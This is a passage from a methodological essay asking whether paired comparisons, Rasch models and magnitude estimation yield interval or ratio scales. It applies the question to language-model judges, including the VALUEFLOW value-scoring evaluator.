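Michell raises a more fundamental objection in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004). Suppose a person answers a question correctly whenever their ability, plus a random error, exceeds the question's difficulty. Without the error, a correct answer shows only that the ability exceeds the difficulty. Error-free data, which psychologists call a Guttman scale, would therefore show the order of people and questions but not the distances between them. All the information about distances comes from how often errors change the answers, and to convert those frequencies into distances, the model has to assume a shape for the error distribution.

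The gaps between texts on the scale can depend on how the model assumes a judge's errors are distributed. Suppose a judge calls three texts "fair" 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. The Rasch model assumes logistic errors, which puts the texts at 0, 1 and 2 logits, with equal gaps. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the second gap is 91% as large as the first. If all errors within a fixed range are equally likely, it is 65% as large.

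More judges can help to choose between these shapes. Suppose a second judge calls the same texts "fair" 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. This judge is 1 logit stricter than the first on every text. If all errors were equally likely, severity would be measured in percentage points, and the second judge would be stricter by 23, 23 and 15 points, so no single severity would fit. These data therefore count against equally likely errors, but they would hardly distinguish logistic from normal errors, which give almost the same answer.

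Michell accepts that the cancellation conditions can provide evidence of equal gaps even when the shape of the errors is unknown. He still considers evidence extracted from errors second best. In other sciences, reducing error makes measurement more precise, but here it would leave only an order. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they disappear when it clears. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), he argued against Klaas Sijtsma that this is a genuine paradox.

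The gaps may be real despite the paradox. Someone who compares the lengths of sticks by eye makes more mistakes when the sticks are nearly equal, so the mistakes contain information about the differences. A person with perfect eyesight would make no mistakes and would report only which stick is longer, but the sticks would still differ by definite amounts. The paradox does show that the evidence for the size of the gaps depends on the errors, so researchers need to know where the errors come from.

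This is a practical problem with AI judges, because researchers can remove much of the randomness. Choi and colleagues set the judges' temperature, which controls random variation in output, to 0. Differences between a judge's ratings of the same text then come mainly from the typos, line breaks and synonyms introduced into the instructions. A judge that ignored those changes would look ideally consistent, but its repeated ratings would add no information about the gaps between texts. The estimated spacing would then depend heavily on the measurement model's starting assumption that latent scores follow a normal distribution.

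### Are probabilities something a judge shows us?

Andrew Kyngdon raised a different objection in 2008. Representational measurement maps observed relations onto numbers, and he argued that the Rasch model has no genuine system of observed relations to map. A researcher can observe that a judge preferred one text to another, but the model's equations concern probabilities, which nobody observes directly in a person.

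In *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, their reply to Kyngdon, Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008) agree that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but they don't think Kyngdon has shown that it never could. Whether it can depends on what counts as an observed system of relations. They call this an unsettled philosophical question and suspect that Kyngdon's standard is too strict.

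Kyngdon's objection is weaker for language models whose output probabilities are available. A researcher can then see how likely a judge is to give each text a 4, and can test the cancellation axioms on those probabilities without first assuming logistic errors. The results would describe that judge with that prompt, and might not hold after a change as small as reversing the questions.

Some supporters of these models make a weaker claim. The psychometrician Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, justifies the intervals by their relation to responses. When the Rasch model fits, equal gaps mean equal changes in the log odds of success. For value ratings, a gap of one logit between two answers would describe how the judges rate them. That is enough to predict ratings and to correct for a lenient judge. Michell replies that this usefulness can't show that the attribute itself has equal gaps.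 For fairness, nobody has yet explained what in a text would make one step as large as another.

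## Do paired comparisons yield an interval scale?

Judges who give direct ratings bunch their answers on a favourite number. Paired comparisons avoid this because the judge only says which of two texts expresses fairness more strongly. But a single comparison shows only their order, so a statistical model has to estimate how far apart they are from how often the judge picks one over the other, much as the Rasch model estimates distances from ratings.

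### Overlapping impressions

Thurstone published such a model in 1927, a year before he described the card-sorting method. A judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting many times doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that each sample makes a slightly different impression every time. The impressions of text 1 spread around an average, S₁, in a normal curve with standard deviation σ₁, and the judge picks whichever text makes the stronger impression at that moment. The gap between the two averages is then:

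S₁ - S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² - 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the win rate of text 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 for a win rate of 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 2.33 for 99%. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The correlation r is positive if, for example, a generous mood improves the judge's impression of both texts.

A judge's choices can't determine all these quantities without further assumptions, so Thurstone set out five cases that simplify the formula in different ways. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated (r = 0) and that all texts are equally ambiguous (the same σ). With σ as the unit, the formula becomes S₁ - S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, so a 75% win rate means a gap of 0.95. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

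When texts differ in ambiguity, equal win rates can correspond to unequal gaps, as Thurstone (1927) showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Suppose texts X, Y and Z have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Y is 1 unit ahead of X, and Z is 1.5 units ahead of Y. Y then beats X 71% of the time, and Z beats Y just as often, although Z's lead is 50% larger. Thurstone thought that equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for a set of identical-looking weights, but hardly for English compositions. Advice from an AI assistant is more like the compositions. "Divide the bonus in whatever way feels right to everyone" might seem very fair on one reading and evasive on the next. Thurstone's later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, proposed a criterion for deciding when a set of data needs unequal standard deviations.

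The closest early precedent for scaling values is Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, in which 266 students judged which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of 19 offences. Thurstone fitted a scale to their answers, then used it to calculate what percentage of students should judge one offence in each pair more serious than the other. For example, the scale implied that 83% would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some of the other figures were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone considered this as close as one could expect with 266 students. However, this was an easier test than predicting new answers, because he had fitted the scale to the same ones.

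### Three to one, twice

Most current work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If θ is a text's latent score in logits, then:

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

The log odds that A beats B are therefore θ(A) - θ(B). Because these differences add along a chain of comparisons, the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C. Each gap is ln 3, or 1.10 logits, so the gap between A and C is 2.20 logits. A should then beat C at odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model.

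We can test this prediction by asking the judge to compare A and C directly. The prediction is much stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, discussed earlier, which only requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time. A judge who picked A over C 80% of the time would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the odds would be 4 to 1 instead of the predicted 9 to 1.

Such a failure would count against the logistic curve, but another curve might still fit those three texts. A second set of three texts allows a test that doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Suppose A′ also beats B′, and B′ beats C′, each by 3 to 1. If win rates depend only on gaps and rise with them, A must beat C exactly as often as A′ beats C′. This is the joining axiom applied to win rates instead of direct judgments about gaps. If A beat C 90% of the time and A′ beat C′ only 80% of the time, no single curve could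 explain both results.

A good overall fit is a poor substitute for this test. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's model, Revelle runs the program on 100 random rankings and warns that the fit is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". This happens because random rankings produce win rates near 50%, and the model predicts 50% when it gives every item the same score.

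### What the curve supplies

As with the Rasch model, the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the link function, the assumed curve that turns gaps into win rates. The unit in the table below is the gap that gives a 75% win rate on each curve.

| Win rate | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
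| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The choice between a logistic and a normal link function hardly matters until one text is preferred more than about 90% of the time. At 99%, the logistic gap is 4.18 times the gap at 75%, while the normal gap is only 3.45 times as large. A claim that one text is "four times as far ahead" as another therefore depends partly on the link function.

Thurstone thought that only one curve would give consistent distances for a whole set of items, but he admitted he had no proof that it was the normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the normal and logistic curves usually give very similar fits. In the example above, the normal curve predicts that A beats C 91.1% of the time rather than 90%. Even if we knew the other two win rates exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors.

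Large gaps are also hard to estimate from win rates. If A wins 98 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 3.9 logits, but it is 4.6 with 99 wins and infinite with 100. Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing texts that are close together and adding up the small gaps, provided they have checked that the gaps add up.

### The judge's inconsistency is the unit

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed the standard deviation of a judge's impressions of one item as the natural unit for such scales. He argued that impressions can be measured if they behave as though they were spaced along a line, even though he didn't think they were quantities themselves.

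With this unit, a steadier judge produces larger gaps. Suppose two judges place A and B equally far apart, but one judge's impressions vary half as much as the other's. If the less steady judge picks A 75% of the time, the steadier judge picks it 90% of the time under the logistic curve. The estimated gap is 1.1 logits for the less steady judge and 2.2 for the steadier one. Each judge may still have an interval scale, because halving the variation doubles every gap. But comparing gaps across judges requires a common unit.

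Comparisons from a judge who never wavers provide no unit, as Michell's paradox implies. If the judge always ranks A above B and B above C, the Bradley-Terry model fits better the further apart it places them, so the best estimates are infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates. However we divide the texts into two groups, some text in each group must have beaten a text in the other at least once. A language model that gives the same verdict every time can easily violate this condition, and so can a group of people who largely agree. Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealanders compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession. So many pairs had extreme win rates that Trynes used a version of Thurstone's method for incomplete data.

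Software can hide the problem by returning finite numbers anyway. VALUEFLOW, for instance, improves its estimates in small steps and stops after 50 rounds by default. If there were only two texts and one won all 30 comparisons, VALUEFLOW's default step size would put the winner 5.0 logits ahead after 50 rounds and 7.3 logits ahead after 500, even though the judgments were the same.

### Several judges in one fit

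Combining judges changes the meaning of a win rate. If five models each give consistent verdicts but sometimes disagree with each other, an 80% win rate for A means that four of the five prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a gap of 1.4 logits, but the unit is now based on disagreement between models. Thurstone called the same step "a weak point" in his study of crimes, because he had one verdict per pair from each student instead of many verdicts from one person. He thought pooling judges was reasonable unless they split into groups with different prejudices. Models that disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or proportional ones might be such groups.

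Pooling can also break the multiplication rule when every judge obeys it. Suppose a steady judge and a less steady one both see equal gaps between A, B and C:

| Judge | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Less steady | 60% | 60% | 69.2% |
| Both pooled | 75% | 75% | 84.0% |

Each judge's win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pooled win rates don't. If output A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and the pooled rate doesn't match that prediction. Researchers should therefore test each judge separately before combining verdicts, or at least let the scale's unit differ between judges.

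### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of several texts. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the strongest text, then the strongest of those left, and so on. For three texts:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B) + e^θ(C)) × e^θ(B) / (e^θ(B) + e^θ(C))

If A, B and C are again 1.10 logits apart, this is 9/13 × 3/4, or 52%. With only two texts, the model is identical to Bradley-Terry.

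The additional assumption is Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two texts to stay the same whatever other texts are available. Near-copies can violate it. Suppose a judge puts A above B 75% of the time, and someone adds A′, which is A with one word changed. Under the model, B now has a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of coming first. But if the judge sees A and A′ as the same answer, which in Thurstone's terms means the impressions of them are strongly correlated, B should still come first 25% of the time.

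### How VALUEFLOW turns comparisons into scores

VALUEFLOW uses Plackett-Luce both to build its database of scored texts and to score new answers. The database covers 32 values: twelve from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. For each value, Kim and colleagues collected up to 10,000 short texts. One of these, "reporting a cheater in college", scored +4.1 for justice.

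Five models compare the texts in pairs: Mistral-3.1-24B, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The paper's main text suggests a panel of seven, but the appendix lists these five. The models are instructed to choose the text that supports the value more strongly, and to choose an unrelated text over one that opposes the value. This puts opposition, irrelevance and support on a single dimension. Each text is compared with 30 randomly drawn texts and also appears in comparisons drawn for other texts. The order of presentation is varied to limit position bias.

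Kim and colleagues then fit one set of latent scores per value to the pooled verdicts and rescale the scores to run from -10 to +10. Seven models check whether each score is plausible. If at least two flag a score as implausible, people review the text.

Gemma-3-27B ranks each new answer three times, each time among five anchor texts, one from each of five bands of the scale. The answer's score is the one that makes these ranks most likely. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma because it showed the least position bias.

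New texts can also be placed without anchors. Licht and colleagues trained smaller models to score texts directly, adjusting them until the Bradley-Terry formula gave high probabilities to the choices people had made. With as few as 1,000 labelled pairs, these models could match or outperform much larger ones that only received instructions. This method needs fewer comparisons, but its scores depend on the same logistic curve.

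### What the stability figures show

In a conference presentation by Kim and colleagues, five models rated "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" for benevolence, and their direct ratings ranged from -10 to +10. The paper compares direct ratings with rankings on a larger scale, using human labels from the ValueNet dataset for the last two rows:

| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
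| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts whose sign differs between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Same sign as the human label | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Pairs in the same order as the human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Part of the drop in variance may come from the rescaling. Dividing every rating by 2.5 would cut the variance from 12.6 to 2.0 and the range from 7.1 to 2.8 without making the models agree any better. VALUEFLOW's rescaling can also compress scores, because it sets the most extreme text to -10 or +10. If the latent scores followed a normal curve, the most extreme of 10,000 texts would be about four standard deviations from the mean, and roughly two-thirds of all texts would score between -2.5 and +2.5.

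Squeezing can't change the signs or order of the scores, so the improvements on those measures are better evidence for rankings. But they don't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Squaring every score while keeping its sign would leave those three rows unchanged.

The human checks mostly test order too. In 85.3% of pairs, people agreed with the database about which text expressed a value more strongly. When they sorted texts into six ordered groups, 60.8% of their choices matched the evaluator exactly and 86.7% were at most one group away. Human ratings from -10 to +10 differed from VALUEFLOW's scores by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that gave direct ratings. That result is evidence about distances as well as order, but people's own ratings may have unequal steps.

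Kim and colleagues also found that three rankings of six texts usually give a score within one point of the score after many more comparisons. They preferred Plackett-Luce to Thurstone's model partly because its scores settled faster. But choosing between the models on the spacing they imply would require comparing how well they predict new verdicts.

The 9 to 1 test would be hard to run on the database's own comparisons. 10,000 texts form about 50 million possible pairs per value, and VALUEFLOW samples hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so few pairs come up often enough to estimate a win rate. To run the test, researchers would need to choose some sets of three texts and compare each pair within a set many times.

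### Did the rescaling keep the gaps?

The answer depends on which part of the paper describes the method correctly. The main diagram shows an isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that can rise or stay flat but never falls. Such a curve could turn latent scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 4, 4 and 5. No pair reverses order, but the gaps are no longer equal and two texts are now tied. If Kim and colleagues used this method for the database, its scores would be only ordinal, even if the latent scores were interval.

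The appendix describes a z-score rescaling instead, and states that all reported results use it. The standard deviation cancels out of its formula, leaving:

score = 10 × (θ - mean θ) / (largest distance of any θ from the mean)

The z-score transformation has the form ax + b, so it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Kim and colleagues also tried a rank-based method, which would have made the gap between two scores depend on how many texts lay between them. The z-score version is therefore better for an interval scale, and the appendix is specific enough that it probably describes what they did.

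Its weakness is that the unit depends on the single most extreme text. That text may have won or lost nearly all its comparisons, which would make its position the least certain. If running the fit for longer moved it further out, every other score for that value would shrink. The ratios between gaps would stay the same, but a two-point gap would no longer mean the same thing.

After estimating a new answer's score, the evaluator applies a calibration curve for the value being measured. Kim and colleagues describe this curve only as bounded and monotone, meaning it never reverses the order of the scores. A straight curve can preserve the spacing, but if the curve bends, equal gaps between the database texts don't guarantee equal gaps between the new answers.

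### Human ratings in the mix

For texts that the panel flags, the final score is halfway between the rescaled score and the average human rating. Suppose texts P, Q and R have rescaled scores of 6, 4 and 2, and only R is flagged. If R's average human rating is 8, its final score becomes 5, which puts it above Q. The gap between P and R shrinks from 4 points to 1.

This is a sensible way to correct errors, since the comparisons may have badly misjudged an off-topic text and a person who notices can make its score more accurate. But half of R's score now comes from a direct rating, whose steps may be unequal, while Q's score comes entirely from comparisons. Relabelling the latent scores could not produce this result, because a flagged text and an unflagged one can start with the same latent score and end with different final scores. The reviewers also see the proposed score before giving their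 own, so it may influence them.

Kim and colleagues describe the flagged texts as a small subset, so most gaps are probably unaffected. Researchers whose work depends on distances could avoid the problem by leaving flagged texts out of the anchors.

### One point becomes one logit

The evaluator puts the anchors' rescaled scores directly back into the Plackett-Luce formula as latent scores. The formula's latent scores are in logits, so one point on the -10 to +10 scale becomes one logit. A text at +7 should then have odds of e² to 1 of beating a text at +5, which means winning 88% of the time.

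The rescaled scores can be read as logits only if the most extreme text happened to be exactly 10 logits from the mean in the original fit. Suppose it was 5 logits from the mean. Rescaling then doubles every distance, so texts at +7 and +5 were originally only 1 logit apart, which implies a win rate of 73%. Reading the rescaled gap of 2 as logits would give 88%.

This formula fixes the unit of the latent scores but not their zero. Hamilton and colleagues show that the quantities e^θ are unique up to a common multiplier, so one can add a constant to every θ but can't stretch the gaps between them without changing the predicted win rates. Kim and colleagues justify the rescaling by writing that the scores are identifiable "only up to an affine transform", which would leave the unit free too. That is true of interval scales in general, but not of scores in this formula. Researchers can still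 report the scores in any unit, as long as they convert them back before using the formula.

The human comparisons give a rough idea of how far off the unit might be. The average gap in VALUEFLOW's scores was 6.44 points when people agreed with its order and 2.80 when they disagreed. (The accompanying text swaps these two figures, but the table and the conclusion drawn from it fit this reading.) The last two rows below show what the logistic curve predicts if the gaps between the tested pairs were spread evenly from 0 to 12 points:

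| | Agreement | Average gap when people agree | Average gap when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 85.3% | 6.44 | 2.80 |
| One logit per point | 94% | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 logits per point | 86% | 6.5 | 2.8 |

On this assumption, one point corresponds to about 0.4 logits for people, and +7 would beat +5 only 69% of the time. The judge in VALUEFLOW is Gemma, which may be more consistent than a group of people, so a point could correspond to a different number of logits for Gemma. The averages also cover the whole scale and all the values, so we can't tell from them whether a point corresponds to more logits in some parts of the scale, or for some values, than in others.

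Using the wrong unit changes the score of a typical answer very little. Suppose the anchors are at -8, -4, 0, +4 and +8, and all three of Gemma's rankings place an answer between 0 and +4. Before any final calibration, the fit gives the answer a score of 2.0. If one of the rankings places it between +4 and +8 instead, the score is 3.4. If the fit used half a logit per point instead, the two scores would be 2.1 and 3.3. The fit mostly places an answer between its neighbours, so the spacing of the answers depends almost entirely on the spacing of the anchors.

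Researchers could check that spacing by having Gemma itself compare many pairs of unflagged database texts that are two points apart, some around -6, some around 0 and some around +6. Gemma would compare each pair repeatedly in both orders. If the higher-scored text won an average of 70% of the time in all three places, the unit would be wrong, but Gemma's comparisons would suggest that the gaps are equal. If it won 88% of the time at the ends and 60% in the middle, two points would represent different distances in different parts of the scale, unless the texts in the middle were more ambiguous.

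## Can judges report how many times stronger one thing is than another?

Paired comparisons give an interval scale at best, so they can't show that A is twice as fair as C. Psychologists have also asked people for the ratio directly. Stevens, who named the types of scale, developed the best-known method, magnitude estimation, in the 1950s. To measure loudness, for example, the experimenter plays a reference tone and calls it 10, and the judge gives every other tone a number in proportion to how loud it seems, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets a 20.

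In *Judgment Data*, a guide for linguists, Schütze and Sprouse (2011) explain that Stevens wanted magnitude estimation to avoid the uneven steps of rating scales. The reference serves as a unit, and judges can use any positive number, so the scale has no upper limit. But the method works only if people can perceive ratios and express them correctly as numbers.

### The power law

Stevens found that the numbers people gave usually followed a power law:

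ψ = k × I^α

Here I is the physical intensity, ψ is the judge's number, and k depends on the number given to the reference. The exponent α describes how quickly the judge's numbers grow with intensity. For the length of lines it is about 1, so a line twice as long gets twice the number. Stevens reported about a third for brightness, so it takes eight times as much light to double the number. For electric shocks he reported about 3.5, so it takes only 22% more current.

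Stevens and his colleagues tried to show that these numbers were more than a habit of speech by running experiments without numbers. In cross-modality matching, people adjust one sensation until it seems as strong as another, for example by squeezing a handgrip as hard as a light seems bright. Suppose the numbers people give grow as the 0.3 power of one stimulus and the 0.6 power of another. When people match the two directly, the second should grow as the 0.5 power of the first, because 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The few direct tests of this prediction have mostly confirmed it.

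Researchers soon applied magnitude estimation to opinions. Thurstone had asked students which of two offences was more serious. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used magnitude estimation to measure how much more serious one offence seemed than another. Stevens fitted a power law to their results for thefts of different sums and got an exponent of about 0.17, which means that a thief would have to steal about 60 times as much for the crime to seem twice as serious.

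Most opinions have no sum of money attached. The political scientist Milton Lodge therefore recommended cross-modality matching as a check in *Magnitude Scaling* (1981). People express the same opinions twice, for instance by giving numbers and by drawing lines. Since both kinds of response have an exponent of about 1, an opinion that gets twice the number should also get a line twice as long. If it does, people are using the same proportions in both responses, though the check can't show where those proportions come from.

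### One comparison or two?

Doubts about whether people can judge ratios are older than Stevens's method. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, describes how the Belgian physicist Plateau asked eight artists to paint a grey midway between a black disk and a white one. The artists worked in different light but produced almost identical greys. In 1872 Plateau derived a power law from these greys by assuming that "midway" meant equal ratios. Equal differences fitted the greys just as well, and Plateau admitted in a footnote that ratios merely seemed "more rational".

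If people can judge both differences and ratios, they should find a different midpoint for each. Between strengths of 1 and 9, the midpoint for differences is 5, which is 4 away from each end, and the midpoint for ratios is 3, which is three times 1 and a third of 9. In 1954 the psychologist Wendell Garner asked 18 listeners to find both midpoints between two tones, and 13 of them set the same loudness both times. Warren Torgerson reviewed results like this one in 1961 and concluded that "the subject perceives only a single quantitative relation between stimuli".

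A judge who perceives only distances along a line can still answer questions about ratios. Suppose four answers about the bonus lie at equal steps, and the judge has a habit of saying "twice as fair" for one step:

| Answer | Steps above D | Reported difference from D | Reported ratio to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reported ratios are perfectly consistent, with B twice as fair as C, C twice as fair as D, and B four times as fair as D. They would also pass Lodge's check if the judge drew lines by the same rule. But the judge has no sense of zero fairness. If the judge were in the habit of saying "three times" for one step, the reported values would have been 1, 3, 9 and 27.

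### How to tell ratios from differences

Ratio judgments alone can't show whether a judge is dividing or subtracting. Rose and Birnbaum point out that taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference, so both models fit the same judgments. Researchers therefore have to ask judges for both ratios and differences of the same things and compare the answers.

Suppose four texts have strengths of 8, 6, 2 and 1. The difference between 8 and 6 is larger than the difference between 2 and 1, but the ratio is smaller (1.33 versus 2). A judge who can assess both differences and ratios must therefore rank these two pairs in opposite orders when asked about each. A judge who gives the same order both times is probably making the same comparison for both questions.

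Researchers don't know the strengths in advance, so they ask judges for both the ratio and the difference in strength for many pairs of texts, then check whether the two sets of judgments rank the pairs differently. Both texts in the pair have to vary, because if every text is compared with the same one, the ratio and the difference always rise together. A few texts may also not be enough. If three texts have strengths of 1, 10 and 101, ratios and differences rank the pairs in the same order, even for a judge who really does judge the two separately.

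If judges can really judge both differences and ratios, their answers would also help to locate the scale's zero. Adding 5 to each of the four strengths leaves the differences unchanged, but the ratios change from 8/6 and 2/1 to 13/11 and 7/6, making the first slightly larger. So a judge who finds the weaker pair's ratio larger rules out a zero 5 units lower.

In most experiments on sensations such as loudness and heaviness, people have put the pairs in the same order whether they were asked to judge ratios or differences. Michael Birnbaum, Clairice Veit and others argued that people subtract in both cases. Part of their evidence comes from more complicated questions, such as how many times larger one difference is than another. The answers to these did behave like ratios. This makes sense because the difference between two equally strong things is zero, even if the scale of strength itself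 has no natural zero.

People can apparently judge ratios of some quantities. Birnbaum and two colleagues found evidence that people use two operations, one for ratios and one for differences, when they judge distances between places from memory. Masin, Brancaccio and Tomassetti (2019), in *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes*, found that a ratio model accurately fitted judgments of length, but not of heaviness or brightness. Most of their participants couldn't judge ratios of brightness in numbers and used other operations instead. Masin and his co-authors suggest that people can judge ratios of extent but not of intensity. A long line contains shorter lines, so a judge can imagine how many of them would fit. Fairness is probably more like brightness, because a very fair answer doesn't contain several slightly fair ones.

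### Doubling, then tripling

For decades, nobody had a direct test of whether people's "twice" and "three times" behave like multiplication. Narens published one in 1996. Let f₂(t) be the tone that a listener sets when asked to make it twice as loud as tone t, and define f₃ and f₆ in the same way. The two main axioms are:

- **Commutativity:** f₃(f₂(t)) = f₂(f₃(t)). Doubling and then tripling gives the same tone as tripling and then doubling.
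- **Multiplicativity:** f₃(f₂(t)) = f₆(t). Doubling and then tripling gives the same tone as going straight to six times as loud.

The axioms apply to all such numbers, not only 2, 3 and 6. If commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions (such as a continuous range of tones), each tone can be given a score φ so that every instruction multiplies it by a fixed factor:

φ(f₂(t)) = c₂ × φ(t)

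The factor c₂ doesn't have to be 2. Suppose "twice" multiplies a listener's loudness by 3, "three times" by 4, and "six times" by 9. Applying "twice" and "three times" in either order multiplies loudness by 12, so commutativity holds. But "six times" multiplies it by only 9, so multiplicativity fails. The listener's judgments are consistent, but the numbers can't be read as the actual ratios of loudness.

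Commutativity fails if an instruction doesn't correspond to a fixed factor. For example, a listener might double the loudness on hearing "twice" but add 10 units on hearing "three times". Starting from 5 units, doubling first gives 10 and then 20, while adding first gives 15 and then 30. No ratio scale could represent both instructions as multiplication for this listener.

Narens's theorem does not fix a single set of scores. If "twice" multiplies every score by 2 and "three times" multiplies it by 3, we can square all the scores, and the factors become 4 and 9. The squared scores describe the listener's behaviour equally well. Multiplicativity allows researchers to choose the version in which "twice" means 2, but the judgments don't require that choice. We can also take logarithms, which turn each multiplication into a fixed step along a line. The judge in the table above, who perceives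 only steps, could therefore pass both tests if the pool of texts also covered the positions in between. So researchers can use the axioms to test whether ratio judgments are consistent, but not whether the judge perceives ratios rather than distances.

### What listeners do

Ellermeier and Faulhammer ran the first test in 2000. Ten people, including the two researchers, adjusted a tone with plus and minus buttons until it was two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a reference. On other trials, they doubled a tone that they had earlier tripled, or tripled one they had doubled. They made each adjustment 15 times. These are one listener's average settings, starting from a reference of 40 decibels:

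| Instruction | Average final level |
|---|---|
| Twice as loud, then three times as loud | 86.5 dB |
| Three times as loud, then twice as loud | 86.9 dB |
| Six times as loud | 81.9 dB |

Doubling and then tripling gave almost the same tone as tripling and then doubling, but both tones were about 5 decibels above the tone for "six times", or about three times its physical intensity. The rest of the group gave similar results. Commutativity (the order makes no difference) held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity (doubling and tripling together match "six times") failed in 16 of those 17.

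Random error can't easily explain this pattern, since the same listeners were precise enough to pass one test and fail the other. On average, doubling and tripling even produced a louder tone than "seven times as loud" did. Making two adjustments in a row might add the same bias twice, so two listeners repeated the experiment with an extra step. They first matched the reference and then made the result six times as loud, and multiplicativity still failed.

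According to Narens, Zimmer (2005) got the same result with fractions. When listeners set a tone to a half, a third and a sixth of the loudness of another, their settings satisfied commutativity but not multiplicativity. A second experiment tested whether a particular kind of curve could convert the spoken fractions into true ones, but for most of the seven listeners no such curve worked. In a study of brightness, commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it.

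Augustin (2010), in *Extensions of Narens' theory of ratio magnitude estimation*, describes commutativity and multiplicativity as generally accepted to be crucial for interpreting such data. Narens concludes from the failures of multiplicativity that methods which assign a number to a stimulus because the instructions named it should be "looked upon with incredulity", especially since loudness and brightness were supposed to suit those methods best. He still thinks commutativity makes it possible to build ratio scales from such judgments, provided researchers estimate the factors instead of assuming they equal the numbers named in the instructions.

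The same method can test the one-operation theory. If tripling and adding are different operations, their order should matter. Starting from a strength of 2, tripling and then adding 4 gives 10, while adding 4 and then tripling gives 18. Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann (2003) asked six people to make a tone two or three times as loud and to make it louder by the difference between two sample tones, in both orders. For four of the six, the order didn't matter, so adding a difference in loudness behaved like another multiplication, as the one-operation theory predicts.

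### Twice as acceptable

In 1996 the linguists Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace used magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable sentences sound to native speakers. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) describes this as estimating acceptability in the same way as brightness or loudness. If a reference sentence has a value of 100, for example, participants give 200 to a sentence they find twice as acceptable. Acceptability is a closer precedent than loudness for judging how strongly a text expresses a value, because the judge reacts to a text and no physical quantity corresponds to the answer.

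Schütze and Sprouse report that participants judging how acceptable sentences are, though free to use any positive number, keep returning to a few round ones, such as multiples of five or ten. In 2011 Sprouse adapted Narens's test to sentences and found that commutativity failed. This is worse than the result for loudness, where the instructions had consistent effects and only the numbers were wrong, because "twice as acceptable" had no consistent meaning. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that participants treat the task as a rating scale without an upper limit, possibly because they have no idea what zero acceptability would be.

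Changing the reference sentence reveals the same problem. Suppose the reference counts as 100 and two other sentences get 200 and 300. If the sentence that got 200 becomes the reference and counts as 100, the old reference should get 50 and the third sentence 150. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, which reanalyses about 20 experiments, compares two versions of one experiment that used different reference sentences. The values from the first version didn't predict the values from the second. Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable, so even the order of the ratings was sometimes wrong.

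In practice, ordinary rating scales do at least as well as magnitude estimation. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods on the same sentences, partly by retesting the same people later. Fixed rating scales and a version of Thurstone's model gave the most stable results, needed fewer participants than magnitude estimation, and agreed well with each other.

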